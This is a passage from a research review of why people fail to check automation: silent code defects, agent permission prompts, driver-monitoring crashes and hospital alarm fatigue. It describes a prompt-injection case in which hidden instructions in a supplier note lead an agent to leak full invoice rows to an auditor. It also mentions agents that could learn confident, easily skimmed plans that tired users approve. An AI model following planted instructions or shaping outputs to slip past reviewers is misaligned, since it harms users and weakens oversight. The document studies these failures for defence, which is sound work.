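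Most users, 57 of 79 (72%), stopped within three days, too soon to form such habits. The interviews suggest that the summaries gave them too little information or saved them too little effort. The study was about preferences, and the researchers did not collect the text of the notifications, so they could not count the errors or measure how many of them users caught.

### Code that passes its checks

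In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) counted errors and gave people minutes to find them. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which passed the check. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

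They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), and one case had no usable outcome. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers traced how far people got in each case:

| Outcome | Cases |
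|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a well-aimed test or question | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

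In 34 of the 43 failures, people never produced a result that showed the defect. A careful reader could have found the mistake in the code on the screen, but nothing pointed to it. Only five failures came from people misreading evidence they had already produced. Their main difficulty was working out what to test, which takes some knowledge of what could go wrong. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

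People rarely knew they had missed something. In 79% of the failures with valid ratings, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checking probably helped, but some of the extra five minutes presumably went on repairing the code after they found the defect.

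A visible failure seems to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a task with a failed check, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the task, but they call it only suggestive.

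Feedback may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had actually worked, and their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the rise. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap.

### When the evidence is several steps back

An AI agent's request can look harmless because the evidence against it is in the agent's earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A note from one supplier contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by copying the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The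 user has approved the auditor, and the file name is unremarkable. Someone who sees only the request can't tell that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 volunteers assigned to each. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. Another added exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

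The last was the researchers' own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones in a sentence: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. People still had to judge for themselves whether this broke their instructions.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ |
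|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

The d′ values follow from the approval rates, counting the denial of an unsafe request as a hit. d′ rises down the table, so people became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. They also became more inclined to deny requests in general (c fell from 0.75 to 0.19), which explains part of the drop in unsafe approvals.

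Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organising that information. People using the ledger approved fewer unsafe requests and decided about five seconds faster. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Because that interval includes zero, it is plausible but not established that the ledger is safer. The evidence that it saves time is somewhat stronger, but the interval for that effect only just excludes zero.

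Even the fastest of these decisions took far longer than a glance. If the programmer took 33 seconds over each of her 14 prompts, she would spend nearly eight minutes of her afternoon on them and might still approve about a quarter of the unsafe ones. The volunteers may also have been more alert than she is, because reviewing requests was their only task and half of the requests were bad.

The ledger did no better than the log on requests that were unsafe because of a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 with each, perhaps because one sentence can't explain a file that has passed through several others. The ledger also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software missed 13 of 120 violations, and a person reviewing those requests would have seen no statement of what was wrong.

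## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right: evidence from driving

Someone who uses a coding agent every day might go for weeks without seeing a harmful request, unlike the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study. People tend to check less when errors are that rare, and some of the best evidence of how this happens comes from drivers who are supposed to watch the road while their car steers itself.

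### How complacency builds up

At first, the programmer reads each command before letting her agent run it. The commands are fine, so she comes to expect the next one to be fine too, and she gradually shifts her attention to her other work. When the agent eventually proposes a command that would delete the wrong folder, she notices too late or not at all.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that this makes people miss failures. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a PC flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored other parts of the aircraft for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any malfunctions it missed. The share that the routine caught stayed the same for some participants and switched between low and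 high every ten minutes for others.

When other work competed for their attention, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes than people whose automation varied in reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

The constant-reliability group included people whose automation was always poor, so the experiment doesn't show that high reliability alone makes people careless. Changes in reliability may have kept the other group alert, much as a failed check seemed to make the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study more careful on the next task.

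The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. Training and instructions also failed to prevent automation bias. This is a bad sign for companies that rely on a line like "AI can make mistakes" under an answer to get users to check it.

### When checking less makes sense

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. An operator with several instruments can't watch them all constantly, so even one who divides their attention as well as possible will miss a failure that comes and goes while they are looking elsewhere. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that operators look less often than they should.

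A simple rule for how often they should look is to check an output when

p × h × L > k

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, h is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the cost of letting it through and k is the cost of the check.

Suppose 2% of family-chat summaries are wrong, and a wrong one leaves the man at the stove confused for five minutes. Opening the chat takes him ten seconds and always reveals any error. Checking a summary therefore saves him an average of 0.02 × 1 × 300 = 6 seconds, less than the ten it takes, so he is right to keep cooking.

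Suppose one in 200 commands the programmer sees is harmful, reading a command takes her 15 seconds and catches half of the harmful ones, and losing the project would set her back eight hours. Each check then saves her an average of 0.005 × 0.5 × 28,800 = 72 seconds. Reading is worth her time as long as more than about one in a thousand commands is harmful.

She is also likely to stop checking long before she has the evidence to justify it. Even if one command in 20 were harmful, she would have about an even chance of getting 13 harmless ones in a row. She would need nearly 3,000 harmless commands in a row to be reasonably sure (at the usual 95% level) that the rate was below one in a thousand. She can only count the commands she has read. If she clicked "allow" on the last ten without looking, the apparent lack of problems is weak evidence that they were harmless, because the damage may not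 have surfaced yet.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied Moray's standard to the flight simulation by calculating how often people should look at the automated task, given what they lose by looking and by not looking. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation strayed further from that strategy than others did, which looks like complacency. However, they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse as trust grows. It therefore remains unclear how much of the classic laboratory result is complacency and how much is people learning to manage several tasks.

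A better test would vary how much harm an error could do. Someone who is saving effort sensibly will read commands that delete files more carefully than commands that list them, even if both are nearly always fine, while someone who is complacent will read both with the same care. Researchers would need to record where people look, because a person can miss an error while looking straight at it.

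### How drivers learned to satisfy the reminder

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, ran two month-long studies of such systems with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both.

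In one study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for a month. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more often with the system on than with it off. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, as one would expect if trust was growing. The third group didn't change much, but its drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system from the start.

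That third group did a lot of motorway driving, so the figure may not apply to drivers in general. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and they may have done so on easy stretches where they would have relaxed anyway. Still, all three groups were more distracted with the automation than without it.

The other study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands for a while, the car flashed a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. Drivers who didn't respond got louder and more urgent warnings. If they still didn't respond, the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

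Over just over 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Drivers typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

| Change from the first week to the fourth | |
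|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | up 26% |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | down 64% |

Around the time of each reminder, the drivers were more often looking away from the road, doing something else or driving with both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner once the reminder had stopped. The second number alone would make them seem to have become more attentive, but they had learned how long they could ignore the car and what response it would accept.

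In a sense this was efficient, because ignoring a reminder brought a quick and certain penalty, while looking away from the road nearly always had no consequences. The drivers got better at avoiding the lockout, but that didn't necessarily make them less likely to crash. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure because the lapses became more frequent but also shorter.

Programmers can develop the same habit with permission prompts. The agent's software records a click on "allow" but not whether the programmer read the command first. If she has learned to click just to make the box go away, a company that counts answered prompts will wrongly conclude that its oversight is working.

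### One second of road in the last five

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles per hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The crash killed the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, recovered data from the camera that tracked the Ford driver's eyes.

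NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the driver's last five seconds before the crash. He had been following directions to a charging station, and his eyes alternated between the car's central screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second limit NHTSA recommends for a single glance.

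The car was supposed to warn him if he looked away for five seconds straight. But looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds restarted the count, so the monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It had warned him twice earlier in the last 30 seconds. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of those seconds looking away from the road.

The road was straight, lit and dry, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had already swerved around it. The Ford's driver was sober, had owned the car since it was new and understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. He told police that he believed a vehicle had stopped in the lane but he hadn't seen it clearly. The Ford gave him no warning of the Honda and didn't brake. The investigators concluded that he didn't respond because he was distracted and relied too much on the automation.

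They had to infer the overreliance from his behaviour, and people also crash while looking at navigation screens in ordinary cars. The Volvo study makes the inference more plausible because it found more distraction when the automation was on.

A second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, killed two people. It is weaker evidence about complacency, because the driver was drunk and doing about 72 in a 45-mile-per-hour zone, but it exposed another problem with the monitoring. A camera image taken two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel, yet the software recorded that she was looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. When investigators sat someone in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone at the top of the wheel, the software made the same mistake every time.

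### Looking back at the road isn't enough

A driver who looks up still needs time to work out what is happening. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment in which Horrey and Wickens made a hazard appear just after drivers had looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Drivers who had looked at a display inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds responded in an average of 1.5 seconds and didn't crash. Those who had looked at it for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds and crashed more often. At the Ford's speed, a car covers about 55 feet in that extra half-second.

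These drivers were steering for themselves. Someone who has left the steering to the car may need longer, since they also have to get their hands back on the wheel and work out what the car is doing. The three seconds in the Tesla study don't measure how long this takes, because a driver can nudge the wheel in response to a flashing light without knowing anything about the traffic.

The programmer has an advantage here because her agent normally waits for an answer, so she can take a minute to remember what it was doing and how her folders are arranged. But nothing requires her to, and she is in the middle of something else.

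### More investigations, but few rates

US regulators are looking at other crashes involving partial automation. NHTSA (2025) told Ford in June 2025 that it knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, including the two fatal ones. In June 2026 it began investigating a Tesla that had hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, reportedly with a driver-assistance system in use. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) put the number of special crash investigations involving Teslas since 2016 at nearly 50. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on further federal filings, parts of which the public can't see. (FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system.)

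These counts don't show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall, because that depends on how many miles people drive with it and on which roads. A filing that lists a system as engaged also doesn't show that the driver had stopped watching. The counts are probably incomplete. Ford, for example, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an online forum.

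NTSB (2026) calls for national performance standards for partial automation and for monitoring that detects distraction better. It wants monitoring systems to consider a driver's pattern of glances over a longer period, as Europe's car-safety testing programme already does for its top ratings. Nobody checks in a comparable way whether a person has read an AI summary.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

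People can be looking in the right place and still miss something because it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up searching sooner when targets were rare.

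The NTSB cites a similar result for driving. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people brief clips of road scenes, 1% of which contained a sudden, obvious hazard, such as a vehicle cutting into the lane. People missed 57% of the hazards. In an earlier experiment, where half of the clips contained hazards, people missed 20% of them after seeing less than half a second of video. The researchers had adjusted the length of those clips to produce that score, so the two miss rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

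Part of the effect may be sensible. When errors are rare, most suspicions are false alarms, so a person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold:

c = ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d′

Here p is the base rate of errors. The table applies this to the person in the invented example, who had a d′ of 1.15 and saw errors in 2% of outputs. The percentages cover only the outputs the person looks at.

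| How bad a missed error is | Best c | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as a needless rejection | 3.38 | 0.3% | Almost none |
| 10 times as bad | 1.38 | 21% | 2.5% |
| 49 times as bad | 0 | 72% | 28% |

The person in the example had a c of 1.38, so they acted as if a missed error was ten times as bad as a needless rejection. That may be about right for a family dinner. But a deleted project could easily be a thousand times as bad as a needless "deny", and someone who brings the same habits to both kinds of decision approves far too much.

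The prevalence effect also limits what laboratory studies can show about AI output. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe. If only one in a hundred had been, the volunteers would probably have approved a larger share of the unsafe ones.

### What carries over from cars to AI output

People checking AI output face the same conditions that make drivers careless. Errors are uncommon, people have other things to do, and a long run without trouble makes the next output look safer. As AI models improve, their errors become rarer and so harder to catch. Improvement can still reduce the number of missed errors. If errors fall from 2% to 0.5% of outputs and the catch rate halves from 17% to 8.5%, people miss about 23 errors in every 5,000 outputs instead of 83. But anyone who relies on people to catch the remaining errors should expect them to catch a smaller share than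 before.

A driver is in most ways better placed to check a system than someone reading notifications. The driver watches one continuous scene and can see if the car drifts towards the barrier. A near miss is frightening enough to make most people more careful for a while. A notification disappears and leaves nothing to watch, so the man at the stove sees nothing that would correct his trust.

The Honda in San Antonio was also visible through the windscreen, so a driver only had to look for long enough to see it, whereas looking longer at a summary doesn't reveal a silent error.

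Drivers' lapses are alarming because drivers have a few seconds at most to react to a stopped car. Most AI output, by contrast, can't kill anyone, and people don't have to check much of it right away. So crash reports don't show that people should read every line an AI writes for them.

### Losing the skill to check

Complacent people could catch an error if they looked, but people who leave a task to a machine may, over time, lose the ability to recognise a mistake in it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as the machine does more, but they still have to step in when it fails, often in the most difficult cases.

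Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and knowledge that supervision needs. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which users would then scrutinise even less.

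Their position paper draws on other people's studies and programmers' accounts, and reports no new experiment. One programmer called approving an agent's work "stultifying," and research on experienced developers found that they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are good descriptions of shortcuts, but they don't show that the developers had lost any skill, because they might have found the errors if they had read the code.

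The paper also cites early evidence that people show less connectivity between parts of the brain while writing essays with a language model. This doesn't show that they became worse at spotting errors in an essay, and they were using AI to do a task, whereas the claim is about supervising it. The most direct test would measure what share of errors the same people catch before and after months of supervising agents, and compare the results with those of people who kept doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues don't cite such a test. The feedback loop is also a prediction that nobody has yet shown happening in a deployed agent.

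The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It answers that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise a chain of actions as it happens, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The first point is a good one for permission prompts, but it applies less well to summaries, which are closer to search results.

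Skill loss probably matters little for the man at the stove, who won't forget how to read his family's messages. It matters more for the programmer, because her chance of noticing a wrong folder depends on having typed similar commands herself. A beginner who has always used an agent may never have learned what a dangerous command looks like.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do some of the work without AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes giving people some tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, so that they stay able to judge the results. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This would measure the catch rate directly, and it might also counter the prevalence effect by making errors less rare. An employer could do this with harmless test commands, but planting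 false news about someone's family would be hard to justify. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

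## What too many alarms do to attention: evidence from hospitals

People check less when errors are rare. They also respond less to warnings when most are false alarms. Much of the evidence for this comes from hospitals, where equipment alarms interrupt staff all day.

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood pressure looks abnormal, and a nurse has to go to the patient to check whether anything is wrong. Prescribing software shows a pop-up when a doctor orders something that might harm the patient or leaves out a required step, and the doctor can respond after reading a sentence or two. The pop-ups are a closer comparison to the brief looks people give AI output, partly because the software records how many seconds each one stays on the screen.

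### Alarms that need no answer

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm recorded over 31 days in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

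Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart gave only a weak signal at some electrodes, set off 45% of these alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Even brushing teeth can make a healthy heartbeat look like a lethal one on most of the monitor's channels.

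An alarm can also be correct and still need no action. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Excluding one unusual patient, whose implanted device stopped each episode, 168 of these alarms were true. Only 12 of the episodes they detected lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

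Some of the alarms were avoidable. One patient had a lasting heart-rhythm disorder and a pulse slightly above the monitor's standard limit. Nobody adjusted the settings, so the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### How long nurses take to respond

Alarm fatigue occurs when people exposed to many alarms that need no action respond to alarms more slowly or not at all. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) looked for it in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They put up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital, filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours, and timed how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in after an alarm. Only 13% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 1% of those on a general ward, were actionable, meaning they led to treatment or a bedside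 consultation, or should have.

Nurses took longer to respond when the same patient had set off more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

These times come from a statistical model. In the raw data for the ward, the median response was a little faster after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). But after 80 or more alarms, one alarm in ten went unanswered for over an hour, compared with 25 minutes after fewer than 30.

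The study was too small to rule out other explanations. Patients with many alarms may have been ill in different ways, and their nurses may have been busier.

The team's larger study did not find the same effect. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that it covered 100 patients, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Other things did:

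- Nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for potentially fatal heart rhythms and in 10.4 minutes to other alarms.
- They responded in 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and in 10.7 minutes if not.
- Nurses with less than a year's experience took 4.4 minutes, and more experienced nurses took 8.8.

The nurses seem to have been estimating how likely each alarm was to matter. They were apparently good at it, because they responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* That average is based on at most 50 of these alarms, so it is not very precise.

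The null result also doesn't rule out slower learning. If a nurse has heard thousands of pointless alarms over several years, another 50 in one afternoon may not change her behaviour much. The gap between new and experienced nurses fits this explanation, but it could also exist because experienced nurses are better at knowing which alarms can wait. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue and still lack good evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms.

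### Deaths and injuries

Slow responses to alarms sometimes kill patients. Health care organisations reported 98 alarm-related events to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, between January 2009 and June 2012, according to the commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). Eighty patients died and 13 permanently lost some function. In one case from 2010, a racing heart and falling oxygen levels set off alarms for a man in intensive care with a head injury. Staff took an hour to respond, and by then he had stopped breathing.

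Most reporting is voluntary, so the true number is higher and the figures can't show a trend. A separate US government database contains 566 reports of alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010.

The commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but other causes overlap with it. In 36 of the 98 events, someone had wrongly turned an alarm off, and in 25, staff couldn't hear the alarm everywhere they needed to. Exasperated staff may have turned off some of the alarms in the first group, but alarms that staff can't hear are a separate problem. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, still require alarm safety in accredited hospitals.

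### Why a good monitor gives mostly false alarms

Most of the rejections in the invented example were wrong because errors were rare. For the same reason, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if the monitor is quite accurate. Suppose it makes 10,000 checks and the patient has a real problem in 1% of them. It detects 95% of real problems (its sensitivity, or hit rate) and sounds no alarm in 90% of the checks where nothing is wrong (its specificity).

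| | Real problem (100 checks) | No problem (9,900 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 990 |
| No alarm | 5 | 8,910 |

The share of alarms that are real is the positive predictive value:

PPV = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Here p is the base rate of real problems. In this example the result is 95 / 1,085, or about 9%.

Making the monitor better at detecting problems hardly helps. If it caught all 100, the share of real alarms would still be only 9.2%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% instead would lift the share to 49%. But manufacturers deliberately accept low specificity, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out, presumably because a missed cardiac arrest is much worse than a wasted trip to the bedside.

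The monitor is much more reliable when it stays silent than when it sounds an alarm. Only five of the 8,915 checks with no alarm miss a real problem, about one in 1,800.

### Answering alarms as often as they are right

If nurses couldn't tell alarms apart, they should answer either all of them or none. By the same rule that made it worthwhile for the programmer to read her commands, they should answer them all if missing a real problem is more than about 11 times as bad as making the trip, which is plainly true for a possible cardiac arrest.

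In a 1995 experiment that Bonafide and colleagues cite, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that many people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are real. Psychologists call this probability matching, or response matching. People answer about 90% of alarms when 90% are real, and about 9% when 9% are real.

Matching is a poor strategy if people choose at random which alarms to answer. In the example, they would answer about 95 of the 1,085 alarms, and about eight of those would be real. They would therefore respond to only 8% of the problems, even though the monitor would detect 95% of them.

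The filmed nurses did much better than that because they decided which alarms to answer based on the type of alarm and what they knew about the patient, rather than at random. So a low response rate isn't necessarily dangerous, as long as people have other information to identify the alarms worth answering. The equipment didn't always provide this information. In the first video study, most alarms also sent a text to the nurse's phone, but the text gave only the room number and the word "monitor."

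### Pop-ups that close in three seconds

Doctors dismiss most pop-ups about drug safety. Prescribers override 49–96% of them, according to a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). More recent figures are near the top of that range. Doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023). *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software there produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for inpatients.

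Overriding an alert can be the right decision, since the doctor may already know about the interaction and have a plan for it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of them. Reviewers checked 496 of the overrides and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks that included heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

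The reviewers sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, so the 68% may not hold elsewhere. Still, the finding shows that an override rate can't substitute for a catch rate, because overriding is the right response to a wrong or irrelevant alert.

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) measured how long pop-up alerts stayed open. It covered 1.2 million alerts shown to 3,796 doctors and other clinicians at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. The figures exclude drug-interaction alerts because the software couldn't time them accurately.

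| | Hospital inpatients | Outpatient clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Closed in under 2 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Closed in under 3 seconds | 67% | 39% |
| Closed in under 4 seconds | 80% | 62% |
| Median time open | 2.4 s | 3.6 s |

These times are the closest medical parallel to a one-second look at AI output, and they include the time it took to find and click the button.

Some of the alerts can be read that fast. One used seven words to tell staff that a patient's eyes were dilated and ask them to offer sunglasses, which takes less than two seconds to read at average speed. But another common alert, about a missing weight needed to calculate doses, has 36 words and takes about nine seconds to read. For inpatients, alerts in that category typically stayed open for 2.1 seconds, long enough to read about eight words.

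A doctor who has seen the same alert many times can recognise it without reading it, so a quick click doesn't prove that she ignored it. But if she recognises the alert by its shape, she is likely to miss a change in the wording. This is a particular problem for the programmer, whose permission prompts look much the same each time even though the command in them changes.

Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on alerts about patient safety and 2.6 seconds on other alerts. They may have recognised the important ones and read them more carefully. But safety alerts were also rarer, and more of them probably required clinicians to type something or change an order, which could also explain the extra time. Elias and colleagues couldn't tell whether spending longer on an alert led to better decisions.

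### Habituation or overload

Two explanations for alarm fatigue lead to different remedies. One is habituation, a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. If habituation is the main cause, people should respond well to a new alert and then less and less, and changing how the alert looks might help. The other is overload, having too much information and too little time or energy to pick out what matters. In that case, sending fewer alerts or giving people less complicated work should help.

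Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders (for example, to offer a vaccine or order a test) and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so most of the evidence comes from the reminders.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. If that effect is causal, extra reminders can lower the total number clinicians accept. Suppose a doctor gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with a fifth it falls to 9.8%, or 0.49 per visit.

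Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient in the same year. The total number of patients or visits made no clear difference, so being busy in general seems to have mattered less than getting many reminders at once.

To test for habituation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder. It probably fell because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. They concluded that the data supported overload rather than habituation.

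The case against habituation is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Six new reminders are not many, and the clinicians already received thousands of others a year, so they may have been used to reminders before the new ones appeared. The researchers treated repeated reminders as a sign of low information, but repetition should also cause habituation. A doctor who dismisses the same reminder for the fifth time could be doing so because it contains nothing new or because they are used to it.

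The case for overload also has a gap, because ignoring reminders could cause repeats, rather than repeats causing doctors to ignore reminders. A reminder that a doctor ignores may well appear again at the next visit. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats when they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Some of this repeated overriding is surely habit, and some is doctors sticking to a sensible decision about the same patient.

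Other evidence suggests habituation. In a randomised trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' responses to pop-ups about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. At Duke, a new alert about high blood pressure stayed open for a median of 10 seconds in its first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. That alert asked doctors to choose a reason or a plan, so they may have become faster just by learning where to click.

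The typical clinician at Duke saw only 12 of these alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total, so time pressure alone can't explain the results there. The timing of an alert may matter more. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician describes opening a patient's chart to do something and dismissing the alerts that appear because they get in the way.

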